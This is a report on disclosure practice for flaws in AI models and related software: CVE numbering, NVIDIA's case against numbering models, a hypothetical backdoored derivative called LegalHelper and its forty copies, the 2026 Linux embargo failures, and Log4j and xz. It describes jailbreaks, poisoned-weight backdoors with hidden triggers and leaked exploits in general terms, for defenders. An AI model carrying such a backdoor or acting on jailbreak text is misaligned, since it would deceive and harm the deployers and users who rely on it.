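The EU AI Act does not require an independent researcher who finds a dangerous capability, or a hub that hosts the model file, to report it to the AI Office. The researcher can write to the Office voluntarily or approach the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who can choose whether to formally alert the Office to a model that poses a concrete risk in the EU.

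## Whether a model can have a CVE number

Most organisations learn about flaws in their software through CVE numbers. A number such as CVE-2024-34359 is a name for a flaw, with a short public record attached, and scanners, patch lists and advisories all use it. The nonprofit MITRE runs the CVE Program, and CISA oversees it. The program has assigned numbers to many flaws in the software that loads and runs AI models, but it has not decided whether a flaw in the model itself can have one.

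### How a flaw gets its number

The Program leaves most of the work to CNAs. There are more than 530 of these organisations, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), and each has a defined scope. A software company usually covers its own products, while a research group might cover any flaw it discovers in a product outside every other CNA's scope.

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), a CNA first has to decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability. The definition has two parts: a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and CERT/CC's broader definition, which covers any violation of a security policy. A CNA may not base its decision solely on the type of technology, and the rules give AI as an example. If it can't decide after an honest effort, it should assign a CVE number.

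The CNA whose scope fits best, usually the supplier, gets the first chance to assign a CVE number. If the flaw is public and that CNA declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability and can direct another CNA to number it. OpenAI (2025), the CNA for its own products, numbers flaws in software it distributes but excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behaviour. If someone publishes a jailbreak of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, a Root could overrule OpenAI. While the jailbreak is still under embargo, the 72-hour rule doesn't apply and the finder has to use the CVE Program's dispute procedure.

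Most people who post derivatives are not CNAs, so MITRE acts as their CNA of last resort. MITRE prefers the supplier to request the number, but accepts a request from the finder if the supplier is unwilling or can't be reached. The finder has to identify what is affected, describe the type of flaw, and state a good-faith belief that it is valid and new. MITRE can assign the number before disclosure, but publishes the record only once the flaw is public. It doesn't coordinate disclosure, so a finder with a number still has to work out who has copies of the model and warn them.

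### Why deployers need the number

A vulnerability scanner identifies the programs on a computer and looks up their known flaws. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a scanner that recognises version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, matches it to CVE-2017-9788 and recommends an update. The US National Vulnerability Database requires a CVE number for every entry. When federal rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means listed in that database.

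A flaw without a number is therefore easy to miss, however serious it is. A hospital could scan the open model on its own server every night and never learn of a jailbreak that a researcher had described on a blog. Some scanner companies fill gaps with their own identifiers. *Risks in AI models*, the documentation for Mend's scanner, lists one prefix for flaws that may lack a CVE number and another for malicious packages. These identifiers help Mend's customers but don't give the rest of the industry a shared name for the flaw.

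### Two flaws in the software around models

The Program handles flaws in this software much as it handles any others. CVE-2024-34359 is a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. The package ran the chat template in a model file without restricting what the template could do, so a malicious file could run commands on the user's computer. GitHub assigned the number in May 2024, and version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw by running templates in a restricted environment. A scanner can detect the flaw just by checking the package's version, and updating the package protects users from every file that relies on it. The update doesn't protect them from templates with hidden instructions in plain English.

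The second case is VU#456290 (CVE-2026-80047), a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Some models come with their own Python code, and the library is supposed to ask whether the user trusts this code before downloading it. Prasanna Dabi found that one function downloaded the file first and asked afterwards. If the user refused, the code didn't run, but the file stayed on the computer. CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure, and Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.17.0, released on 9 September 2026.

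In its statement, Hugging Face confirmed the flaw, listed the affected versions (4.57.0 to 5.16.1) and suggested precautions for people who couldn't update. But it disputed CISA's severity score of 7.8 out of 10, which included the highest possible impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Hugging Face said such a score fits a flaw that lets an attacker run code, and proposed 4.3. This seems right, since CERT/CC itself wrote that the library correctly blocked the code from running.

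CERT/CC also warned that the library might later run the leftover file while loading a model the user did trust. Hugging Face replied that this couldn't happen with models from its hub, because the file's location includes a code unique to one revision of one repository. Hugging Face also asked for a demonstration if the finder had one.

Coordinated disclosure worked here because there was one library, one supplier and a new version that users could install. Even so, the machine-readable version of CERT/CC's note lists the affected product only as "Hugging Face Products". The library's name and version numbers are in the note's text, where an automated check may not find them.

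### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests for giving a flaw in a model a CVE number. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the flaw must be specific enough to that model that a number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks almost no flaw meets both. It compares a model to a database behind a badly written website, where the website is at fault if it forwards an attacker's query and the database answers.

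| Attack | NVIDIA's explanation | Where NVIDIA would put the number, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model by questioning it | The service allowed unlimited queries or returned too much detail | The application or service |
| Extracting training data | The model is behaving as expected, so the system around it must limit leaks | The application or service |
| Jailbreaks and other inputs that cause bad outputs | The application failed to detect or limit hostile inputs | The application |
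| Code that runs when a model loads | The file format or the loading software is unsafe | The loading software |
| Backdoors from poisoned training data | Someone has compromised the model itself | Possibly the model |

NVIDIA is clearly right about code that runs on loading, as the llama-cpp-python case shows. Its argument about jailbreaks is weaker. It relies on the first half of the CVE definition and leaves out the second, which covers jailbreaks. It also argues that a jailbroken model is only applying its parameters as trained, but a program with an ordinary bug is only running the code its programmers wrote. (Training the refusals away is different. The rules generally don't count well-documented changes by an authorised user as vulnerabilities.)

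Putting the number on the application also leaves many deployers without a warning. Suppose a thousand companies build internal chatbots on the same model, and one jailbreak works on all of them. The Program generally doesn't number flaws in products that were never publicly available, so none of the chatbots would get a number, and the model is the only public product they share.

NVIDIA's best argument is that CVE numbers wouldn't be much use. It says all models are susceptible to these attacks. Cisco found that some resist far better than others, but an attack's success rate is not a discrete flaw that someone can patch. Numbering each of the 33 jailbreak methods that Angell and colleagues tested, separately for each of their 20 models, could create 660 records. If all 660 alerts advised deployers to add a filter, deployers would soon stop reading them.

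Others agree that the CVE system fits models badly but want to supplement or adapt it. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) calls for a global database of AI vulnerabilities because existing databases were designed for flaws in static code. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* proposes the minimum changes needed to reuse the CVE process, though the changes are mostly untested.

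### What would happen if models had numbers

Spring and colleagues, who worked at CERT/CC's parent institute, had already examined this question as a thought experiment. They applied the CVE rules of the time, one by one, to the flaw in CERT/CC's notice about classifiers trained by gradient descent. They concluded that the flaw deserved a CVE number, and only one for all affected systems, because nobody knew a secure way to use the method.

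Several of CERT/CC's own analysts preferred to treat the flaw in gradient descent as a general type of weakness rather than give it a CVE number, because nobody owns gradient descent and many organisations have to fix numbered flaws promptly, but couldn't fix this one.

A trained model is easier to number because it is a specific product with a version. CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID, may be a precedent, since Apple fixed it by improving its machine-learning models. However, Apple could deliver those models in a software update.

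For a model without such an update, the researchers used a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from two widely used image-recognition models. They called the imaginary record "CVE-tee". It could give deployers more useful advice than a notice about gradient descent, such as switching to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a T-shirt. But Spring and colleagues also expected several problems:

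- Every released model would have open CVE numbers, because an attacker who understood its defences could get past them.
- Most of the flaws would score above 9 out of 10. The scoring system assumes a reasonable worst case, and people can use the same model in a toy or a car.
- Scanners would have trouble finding affected systems, because organisations often don't list models among their assets.
- Researchers might stop sharing models if they saw a number as a mark against their work.

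They made no firm recommendation, but they expected that assigning CVE numbers to models would add at most several hundred records a year. That estimate now looks far too low if each of the many derivatives on Hugging Face counts separately.

The Program has debated the question since then. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) show that one board member wanted clear limits on AI assignments before outside organisations set their own. The Program's AI working group surveyed its members about specific cases and got "surprisingly mixed results", according to the *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025). By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. The group told the board that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves, according to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025).

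That is close to NVIDIA's position, but "most" allows exceptions. MITRE's catalogue of weakness types, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), also supports a broader view. CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* says that insecure behaviour can count as a weakness whether it comes from code, configuration or data. It adds that many reported AI vulnerabilities turn out to be common software mistakes. For now, whether a particular model gets a CVE number depends largely on which CNA receives the request.

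### One backdoored derivative and forty copies

A backdoor is the best candidate for a CVE number because it is the only case in which NVIDIA would consider assigning one to a model. Suppose a stranger takes the model published by Alder, the invented developer from earlier, trains a backdoor into it and posts the result as LegalHelper. Forty people, unaware of the backdoor, repost it under other names. Twenty-five copies are identical to the original file, ten are compressed, and five have had further training. A researcher then finds the trigger.

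LegalHelper could qualify under the CVE Program's rules, which let a CNA assign a CVE number to a product that someone has modified to make it malicious. The rules don't allow CVE numbers for general-purpose malicious code, so a deceptive model that the attacker built from scratch might not qualify, even if it did the same harm.

The supplier of LegalHelper is the attacker, so the researcher would probably have to ask MITRE for the number. CNAs should normally try to notify the supplier, which here would warn the attacker, but the rules allow a CNA of last resort such as MITRE to skip this step.

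| Part of the record | What it could contain | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Affected product | LegalHelper, all versions, with its address and fingerprint | A scanner that searches by name would miss all forty copies |
| The 25 identical copies | Their names, found by matching the fingerprint | Copies that people post later, until someone updates the record |
| The 10 compressed copies | "Affected" if the trigger works, otherwise "unknown" | Compression changes the fingerprint, so someone has to find and test each one |
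| The 5 copies with further training | "Unknown" until someone tests them | Training may have weakened the backdoor without removing it |
| Fixed version | None | The attacker won't release one |

MITRE could publish this record without listing a fixed version, since the rules only recommend including one. The rules also require only one affected product, so a record that named LegalHelper and none of its copies would be valid. The record could list Alder's original model as unaffected, but that model wouldn't fully replace LegalHelper for someone who wanted the legal training.

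It is also unclear how many numbers the forty copies would need. Products that share vulnerable code must share a number, so the identical copies would share one, probably with the compressed copies. When a CNA isn't sure whether products share the vulnerable code, it should give them separate numbers. The five retrained copies could therefore get up to five more, although they came from the same poisoned file.

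NVIDIA calls poisoned weights a discrete artifact that people can track. This is true of one file but much less true of a family of copies, and Spring and colleagues had already warned that derivatives would be hard to track. A CVE number would still be worth having, because it would give the hub, Alder and deployers one name for the problem and one place to look for fingerprints. But a deployer whose scan found no match couldn't conclude that its model was clean.

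Better records of where models came from would help more than additional CVE numbers. If each copy listed the model it was made from, a scanner could trace it back to LegalHelper. However, many repositories in the *ggufdoctor* survey had no traceable original.

### The pilot for flaws that AI finds

In 2026 the Program gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find in other people's software. If Claude finds a bug in a video player, for example, the number identifies a flaw in the video player. Numbering flaws in GPT, Claude or any open model is a separate matter.

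The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out the terms of the pilot, which runs for six months before a formal review. The companies must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and suggest a fix where feasible. They can't assign a CVE number to a flaw if the product's supplier is a CNA. If the product's security policy names another CNA, they must work with that one where possible. Otherwise, they tell the supplier that it may choose its own CNA. If nobody else has assigned a number and published the record after 72 hours, the companies can do so.

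The 72 hours should affect who issues the CVE number, not when the flaw becomes public. The Program's general rules don't allow a CVE record to be the first public notice of a flaw, and the pilot's terms require companies to notify suppliers before disclosure. The distinction matters because three days would be far too short an embargo for most volunteer projects.

The Program's online meeting on 30 July 2026 was also about flaws found by AI. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered, and some participants said vulnerability reports had increased tenfold, according to the CVE Program (2026). A few mentioned attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, but the meeting notes record no decision on whether models can have CVE numbers.

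The large number of reports still makes it harder to extend the system to models. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told the meeting that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers already make it hard to match flaws to ordinary products. Olandt recommended using package URLs, standard identifiers that can point to a component's source. Daniel Larson of CISA described the pressure on CNAs of last resort, which must make decisions based on incomplete reports about abandoned projects with no clear owner. Many reports about derivative models would have the same problems.

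By early August 2026, GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 CVE numbers that year. At a conference that month, Program board member Katie Noble said she didn't think the Program could keep up, according to Cybersecurity Dive. MITRE gives priority to flaws that it can identify with little effort and that are most useful to the public to list. A report of a backdoor in a little-used derivative would probably have to wait if MITRE had to check forty copies.

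## Linux embargoes that failed in 2026

Once a flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it, someone still has to warn the people who distribute the affected code, preferably before attackers hear of it. Linux is the closest parallel in ordinary software to an open model with many derivatives. One project writes the kernel, the core of the operating system, and independent distributors such as Red Hat, Debian and Ubuntu build their own systems on it. Many of them stay on an older kernel for years and copy individual fixes into it. A fix in the original kernel protects a distributor's users only after the distributor ships it too.

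In April and May 2026, working exploits for two serious kernel flaws became public before many distributors had an update ready. Those distributors got no warning of the first flaw, Copy Fail, and learned of the second, Dirty Frag, four hours before the public did.

### A private list with a two-week limit

Distributors normally get advance warning through linux-distros, a private mailing list run by the security project Openwall. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* limits embargoes on flaws reported there to 14 days, though Openwall prefers fewer than seven. When the embargo ends, the finder must post enough detail on the public oss-security list for everyone else to fix the flaw.

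A member distribution needs users outside its own organisation and at least a year's record of releasing security fixes within 10 days of publication. Openwall reasons that a few days' notice does little for users whose distributor takes months to release a fix. Rebuilds of another distribution generally don't qualify, and someone the community already knows has to vouch for the applicant. Each distribution names individuals to receive the messages. They may share a report only with colleagues who need it to prepare the fix, and can't ship an unexplained fix to customers early. Anyone who leaks a report has to tell the list and the finder at once.

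In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, Solar Designer (2023), who runs the lists, conceded that a two-week embargo is too short for processor flaws, which affect many companies at once. Solar Designer thought it lucky that almost nobody had reported one to the lists.

### Why the kernel's security team warns nobody

The kernel project's own security team does not pass warnings to distributors. After Copy Fail, senior kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman explained that the team finds the right developer for each report and gets a fix into the main version of the kernel, which Linus Torvalds maintains. "Once it lands in Linus's tree, our role is over," he wrote in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (Greg KH, 2026). The team has worked this way for most of the time since it started in 2005.

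Its timetable also conflicts with Openwall's. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, the team can hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that others can test it and prepare a large rollout. That period starts when the fix is ready, whereas Openwall's starts when the finder writes to linux-distros, even if there is no fix yet. A finder who told both groups on the same day might therefore have to publish before the kernel developers had finished a fix. For this reason, the kernel project strongly advises finders not to contact linux-distros until the developers have accepted a fix.

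Shepherd (2026) objected in the same discussion that this leaves the finder to do all the coordination, and called the wording of the advice off-putting. Greg KH replied "Great, that's the intention!" and said that contacting linux-distros causes more problems than it is worth.

The two systems also differ in whether they guarantee a public report. Cascardo (2022), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel*, pointed out that the kernel team's limit applies to the fix and not to the report. A finder who deals only with the kernel team may never explain the flaw in public, whereas linux-distros requires publication.

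In March 2026 the security company Qualys said it would stop telling linux-distros about kernel flaws. Solar Designer (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, quotes Qualys's explanation that the list was clearly useful, because members had tested the patches and prepared their updates, but that it was increasingly difficult to deal with two groups whose policies were so different. Qualys apparently changed its mind, since Openwall's records include a Qualys report of a kernel flaw in July.

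### Copy Fail: a public fix that distributors overlooked

Copy Fail is a Linux kernel flaw that lets anyone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it. According to CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found it with help from its AI tool, Xint Code. Several of the dates below come from UCLA's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability copy fail* (2026), and most of the others come from messages on oss-security.

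| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Theori reports the flaw to the kernel security team |
| 27 March | A message on a public kernel list hints at the problem |
| 1 April | The fix enters the main version of the kernel |
| 11 April | Two new kernel releases, 6.18.22 and 6.19.12, include the fix |
| 22 April | The flaw gets a CVE number |
| 25 April | The kernel's CVE team gives it a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 |
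| 29 April | Theori publishes the flaw, and a working exploit is public |
| 30 April | Kernel developers post fixes for older kernels; UCLA mentions reports of attacks |
| 1 May | CISA lists the flaw as under active attack |
| 6 May | CERT/CC notifies 23 vendors |

The fix was public for 28 days before the exploit, twice the longest embargo that linux-distros allows. Distributors could have used that time if they had known which fix mattered.

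Kroah-Hartman thought the severity score should have alerted them. But Solar Designer found that the kernel's CVE team had scored 168 flaws that day, from 7.1 to 9.8, so a 7.8 did not stand out. The description didn't help either, because the CVE team copies its text from the note attached to the code change, which in this case explained the change but not what an attacker could do with the flaw. Solar Designer asked the kernel team to notify linux-distros directly, about a week before publication, of the few flaws that matter most.

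In answer to Shepherd, Kroah-Hartman suggested that the process was hostile only to distributors who don't follow the kernel's stable releases. This defence is weak because five older kernel series that the project still supported, including 6.12 and 6.6, had no fix when the exploit came out. A distributor that followed one of those series exactly would have had no official update to ship. Sam James, who works on Gentoo, warned of the gap that evening in *CVE-2026-31431* (James, 2026). By the next morning, he had tried to adapt the fix to an older kernel, lacked confidence in the result, and attached a workaround that Gentoo would use instead, while Kroah-Hartman was preparing new releases.

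The kernel team knew how serious the flaw was. James quotes Brian Pak of Theori as saying that the company had sent the team a working exploit with its report, and had since learned that such details don't automatically reach distributors. Kroah-Hartman no longer remembered the report; hundreds or thousands of others had arrived since.

Theori was still best placed to give the warning because it knew that the exploit worked and when it would publish. Kroah-Hartman said that nobody had told the CVE team the publication date. Once the fix was in the kernel, Theori could have written to linux-distros a week before publication without breaking either group's rules. But a finder could understandably assume that the kernel team would do this, and the kernel's instructions discouraged Theori from doing it.

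CERT/CC's notice came a week after publication, too late to give anyone a head start. Its table lists the Linux kernel as "not affected", perhaps because the main version already had the fix, and the status of 18 vendors, including Red Hat, Debian and Ubuntu, as unknown.

### Dirty Frag: an embargo of four hours

Dirty Frag combines two flaws in the kernel's networking code to give an ordinary user full control of most Linux systems. It became public eight days after Copy Fail. Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, reported it to kernel maintainers on 30 April, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag*. Another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, independently reported one of the flaws about nine hours later.

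By 5 May, the fix for that flaw was in a public copy of the kernel's code. Kim reported the flaw to linux-distros at 15:01 UTC on 7 May and asked for a five-day embargo. The forum discussion *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early* quotes a condition that Kim would publish everything if a third party released the exploit first. A third party did so the same day. Kim consulted the maintainers and, at their request, posted the full details at 18:59 UTC. Openwall (2026) records that the embargo lasted 0.17 days.

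Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) blamed the missing patches on a "third-party leak" during the embargo, which could have meant that someone on the list had disclosed the flaw. A hacker known as SiCk gave a different account a few hours later, in response to a question raised in an article on the Linux news site LWN about how the flaw had surfaced. *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026) describes how SiCk read the public fix after another researcher, Brad Spengler, publicly compared it to Copy Fail. SiCk recognised what the code change was for, wrote an exploit and published it on 7 May. SiCk knew nothing of the embargo, had no contact with anyone on the list, and apologised to Kim for undermining the work.

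SiCk's account is believable because everything SiCk needed was already public. But it covers only one of the exploits in circulation, so it doesn't rule out a leak. If there was no leak, stricter secrecy on linux-distros would have changed nothing, because the embargo covered only the explanation of the fix, and anyone could read the fix itself two days before the list was notified.

When the embargo ended, distributors were poorly prepared because one of the two flaws had no fix in the kernel. By 8 May, AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had published patches and temporary protections, while Debian, Fedora, SUSE and Amazon Linux were still working on theirs.

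SiCk describes working only from the fix for the first flaw. Unless someone else had already published the second flaw, Kim's full account revealed it before anyone could repair it, and supplied the part that made the attack reliable on most distributions. Kim had agreed to these terms in advance and followed them. A better agreement would have ended the secrecy only for the leaked flaw and kept the other private for the remaining days.

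Schaumann (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, quotes Kim's finding that the first fix also accidentally opened another route to the same kind of attack, which stayed open for about nine days. Distributors might have caught this if they had tested the fix before it became public, as they had done for Qualys, but there is no way to know.

### What the list's records show

The two failures weren't typical. From January to October 2026, Openwall's lists received 139 reports under embargo. The mean embargo lasted 8.62 days and the median 6.73. According to Openwall's policy, members' advance notice is "often around 7 days and sometimes up to 14 days", so the typical embargo in 2026 was about as long as before. The number of reports rose from seven in January and February combined to 22 in October.

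The mean is higher than the median because nine reports took more than 15 days to reach oss-security. Two of these delays were less serious than they look because the flaws had already appeared elsewhere. The longest delay, 57.65 days, was for a report dismissed as "AI slop" in its public notice.

Only four of the 139 embargoes ended days before the agreed date. They were:

- Dirty Frag, after 0.17 days
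- another kernel flaw a week later, after 0.14 days of a planned five or six
- a flaw in a set of basic command-line tools, which turned out to be public already, after one day of a planned week
- a security breach involving certificates from the company eMudhra, after 0.85 days of a planned two weeks

Kernel embargoes recovered after May. Openwall lists twelve more that began between 16 May and the end of October. Most lasted two to seven days, and none ended more than a few hours early.

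These figures cover only flaws that someone reported to the lists. They exclude Copy Fail, which probably did more harm than most of the 139. They also omit any leak that an attacker kept secret.

### Should flaws found with AI count as public?

On 28 April, the day before Copy Fail came out, Jeremy Stanley of the cloud software project OpenStack started a discussion on oss-security called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. He was tempted to assume that anyone could find a flaw that a language model had found, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed that people who ask a model similar questions should expect similar results.

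Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, had already begun to work this way. Tarreau (2026) argued that embargoes now make users less safe, because anyone else who finds the same flaw can exploit it while the developers wait. He also considered people without the best models a threat, since a determined person could run a small model several times and guide it.

Stanley (2026) also gave practical reasons for making reports public. OpenStack had so many reports that handling them privately was causing accidents, which broke embargoes before distributors had proper notice. Developers were also pasting secret reports into public AI services to get help with the fixes. If the reports were public, more volunteers could help.

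Stanley's colleagues objected that some AI companies promise business customers not to learn from their prompts, and that new information was taking about six months to reach public models, longer than OpenStack's 90-day maximum embargo. They added that AI services cost money and take time, so saying that anyone could find a flaw with one is like saying that anyone could find any flaw with enough effort. Bachmeyer (2026) quotes a participant called ROI AI, who argued that public reports help attackers and put more pressure on the volunteers who have to write the fixes.

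Tarreau's own method is to remove unneeded security details from the description of a fix, then merge and release it. Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian, quoted by Obenour (2026), objected to this. A distributor that copies individual fixes into an older kernel can't tell that such a change is urgent, which is roughly what happened with Copy Fail. The missing details do little to hinder an attacker who can recognise a security fix without help, as SiCk did.

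The kernel project adopted much of the argument in May. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* reports that Tarreau said in March that the project's security list received five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Most were sound, but many were duplicates. On 17 May, Torvalds complained that people spent all their time forwarding reports or pointing out that someone had fixed the bug weeks ago. GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but theyre making the security* (2026) quotes the conclusion that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret".

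An earlier version of the kernel documentation allowed public reports of flaws that anyone could find with a widely available scanning tool. The current version requires anyone who finds a flaw using AI to treat it as public. The finder sends the report to a public list but shares the reproducer, the code that triggers the flaw, only with maintainers who ask for it. The stated reason is that several researchers regularly find the same flaw, often on the same day. Because the project releases fixes for public flaws immediately, distributors lose the 7 to 14 days they might have had to prepare.

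Coopersmith (2026) counted the maintainers of the DNS servers BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS among those who seemed to agree. But in October the BIND and Unbound maintainers gave Openwall's lists one to two days' notice of flaws in their software, much as they had in the spring, so they still found a very short embargo useful.

The evidence supports shortening embargoes more than it supports abolishing them. Chen's report came within hours of Kim's, and the kernel team has seen many other duplicates. However, the team doesn't see how often a flaw has only one finder who is willing to wait. Theori used AI to find Copy Fail, and no exploit became public for 37 days. Under the new rule, the report would have been public from the first day, and both distributors and attackers would have had five weeks to notice it. Keeping the reproducer private would have slowed the attackers somewhat, but SiCk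 needed two days at most to write an exploit from a fix.

### How the risk of a leak grows

A finder who wants to warn distributors has to decide how many people to tell. Suppose each of *n* recipients leaks the report with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all of them keep it secret is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Recipients | Each leaks with probability 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
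|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% | 64% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | almost 100% |

A large enough group can't keep a secret for long, even if each member is very reliable. But Openwall's records suggest that members of a well-run list are more reliable than assumed in the middle column. If the list had 100 subscribers and each leaked 0.5 per cent of reports, about 55 of the 139 embargoes would have leaked. Only four ended days early, and at least one of those probably wasn't a leak.

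Real recipients don't leak independently. If they all kept the report in the same online service, and a break-in there was the only danger, the chance of a leak would be the chance of that break-in, however many recipients there were, and the formula would greatly overstate the risk. *p* also varies. It rises for everyone when a flaw is valuable enough for criminals to pay for it, or when the embargo drags on and more colleagues hear about it. It can be close to 100 per cent for a dishonest recipient, and vetting doesn't always catch such people. For example, a trusted maintainer put a backdoor into the xz compression library.

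The formula also leaves out the chance that an outsider finds and publishes the flaw during the embargo. If that chance is *q*, the chance that the flaw becomes public early is 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^*n*. If *q* is 30 per cent and *p* is 0.5 per cent, the result is 33 per cent with ten recipients and 30 per cent with none, so excluding all ten would reduce the risk by only about 3 percentage points.

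In that situation, shortening the embargo helps more. If outsiders had a 5 per cent chance of finding and publishing the flaw each day, the chance of publication would be 23 per cent over five days, 51 per cent over 14 and 90 per cent over CERT/CC's usual 45. The 5 per cent is invented, but the true figure rises as more people search the same code with the same tools, and a visible fix raises it further.

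### Which lessons apply to models

The Linux cases apply most directly to inference engines. When llama.cpp's maintainers fix a flaw in public code, anyone can study the change, but programs that include llama.cpp, such as LM Studio, may take days to ship the fix. The developers of those programs need to hear about a serious flaw before the fix is public, or at least at the same time. Attackers can similarly compare corrected model weights with the old ones.

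Copy Fail also shows why a finder shouldn't assume that the original developer will pass on a warning. A model's developer is under even less pressure to do so than the kernel team, because it often doesn't know who runs or modifies its model. Before agreeing to stay silent, the finder should ask who will warn the others affected and on what date.

Openwall tells finders to consider what recipients could do during the embargo, and this is a good test for models too. Suppose ten companies host a popular open model and 1,000 people have posted derivatives. The companies could add a filter against a new jailbreak within days. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the jailbreak, the chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent. Telling the 1,000 as well would make a leak almost certain, and few of them could prepare anything in time. It would be better for them to learn of the jailbreak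 when it becomes public, along with the many deployers nobody can identify. The real risk would probably be higher in both cases, because model makers have no equivalent of Openwall's list, whose members have agreed to its rules and shown that they can act quickly.

The kernel team's time limit on secrecy starts only when a fix is ready, so a flaw that nobody can fix could stay secret indefinitely. Openwall's deadline still works because it runs from the first report.

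Openwall's rule on what to publish fits open models less well. Full details of a Linux flaw become less dangerous as people install the fix, but a working jailbreak or a method for drawing out a dangerous capability remains useful for as long as people keep copies of the model. The kernel project's compromise for flaws found with AI suits these cases better. The finder can publicly name the affected model and describe the problem, and give the working prompts only to people who need them to test a defence.

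## What software foundations did about Log4j and xz, and could do for models

The Linux kernel's security team fixes flaws but leaves the warnings to others. Many other open source projects belong to a software foundation, a nonprofit that usually owns the project's name and website, sets rules for its maintainers and publishes its official releases. Foundations cannot recall copies of a program, just as developers cannot recall copies of a model, so what foundations have done for programs is a reasonable guide to what they could do for models.

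In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, an Apache Software Foundation project used in thousands of programs. In 2024, one of two maintainers planted a backdoor in xz, a compression library that didn't belong to any foundation.

### Log4j: a private report and a public fix

Log4j records what a Java program is doing. The flaw let attackers run commands on the computer by getting a certain kind of text into those records. The dates below come from the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

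| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 November | The engineer emails Apache a description of the flaw and a working demonstration |
| 29–30 November | Apache's developers propose a fix on public pages |
| 1–2 December | A technology company sees the earliest known use of the flaw |
| 5–6 December | The fix enters the code, and Apache posts a test version without an advisory |
| 9 December | The engineer tells Apache that people are discussing the flaw on WeChat. Reports of attacks appear on Twitter |
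| 10 December | Apache releases version 2.15.0 and publishes the CVE number |
| 14, 18 and 28 December | Three more flaws become public, which versions 2.16.0, 2.17.0 and 2.17.1 fix |

Apache handled much of this well. Somebody read the email, the volunteers had a fix in the code within 11 days, and Apache could assign the CVE number itself because it is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). Its mistake was to work on the fix in public without telling users that the fix was important.

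Apache had judged an embargo impractical because so many people used Log4j. That is a good reason not to warn thousands of companies privately, but it doesn't explain why everyone could read the fix at least ten days before an official release was available. BoundaryX, the Chinese security company behind the WeChat post, had analysed the test version. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that the company had discovered the flaw there, but couldn't verify this. It suggested that projects that write their fixes in public may need to issue the advisory at the same time as the fix. Writing the fix in private would probably have been better still.

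The company that saw the activity on 1 and 2 December thought it was consistent with someone testing the engineer's demonstration, even though it looks like a leak. The Board, which also examined classified information, found no other use of the flaw before 9 December. Five days after the flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit it.

The Board concluded that Apache and the engineer had mostly followed good practice, but that organisations had still struggled. Apache had no list of Log4j's users, and many of them didn't know they had it because it came inside other products. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The organisations that coped best already had good records of their software. Still, fewer attacks succeeded than many experts had predicted, and by July 2022 the Board knew of no significant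 attack on critical infrastructure. It called the flaw an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

The Board also worried about a Chinese rule that requires companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days of finding them. It feared this could give the government time to exploit a flaw before a fix exists. Chinese and Western media reported that the ministry had punished Alibaba for reporting Log4j too late, though the Board couldn't confirm this. Many leading open models are Chinese. If the rule applies to models, a flaw in Qwen that a finder reports privately to Alibaba may also reach the Chinese government.

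### xz: when the maintainer is the attacker

Many Linux systems use xz to compress files. Lasse Collin maintained it alone for years as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful patches in October 2021. Other accounts, which were probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that let its owner run commands on some Linux servers without logging in.

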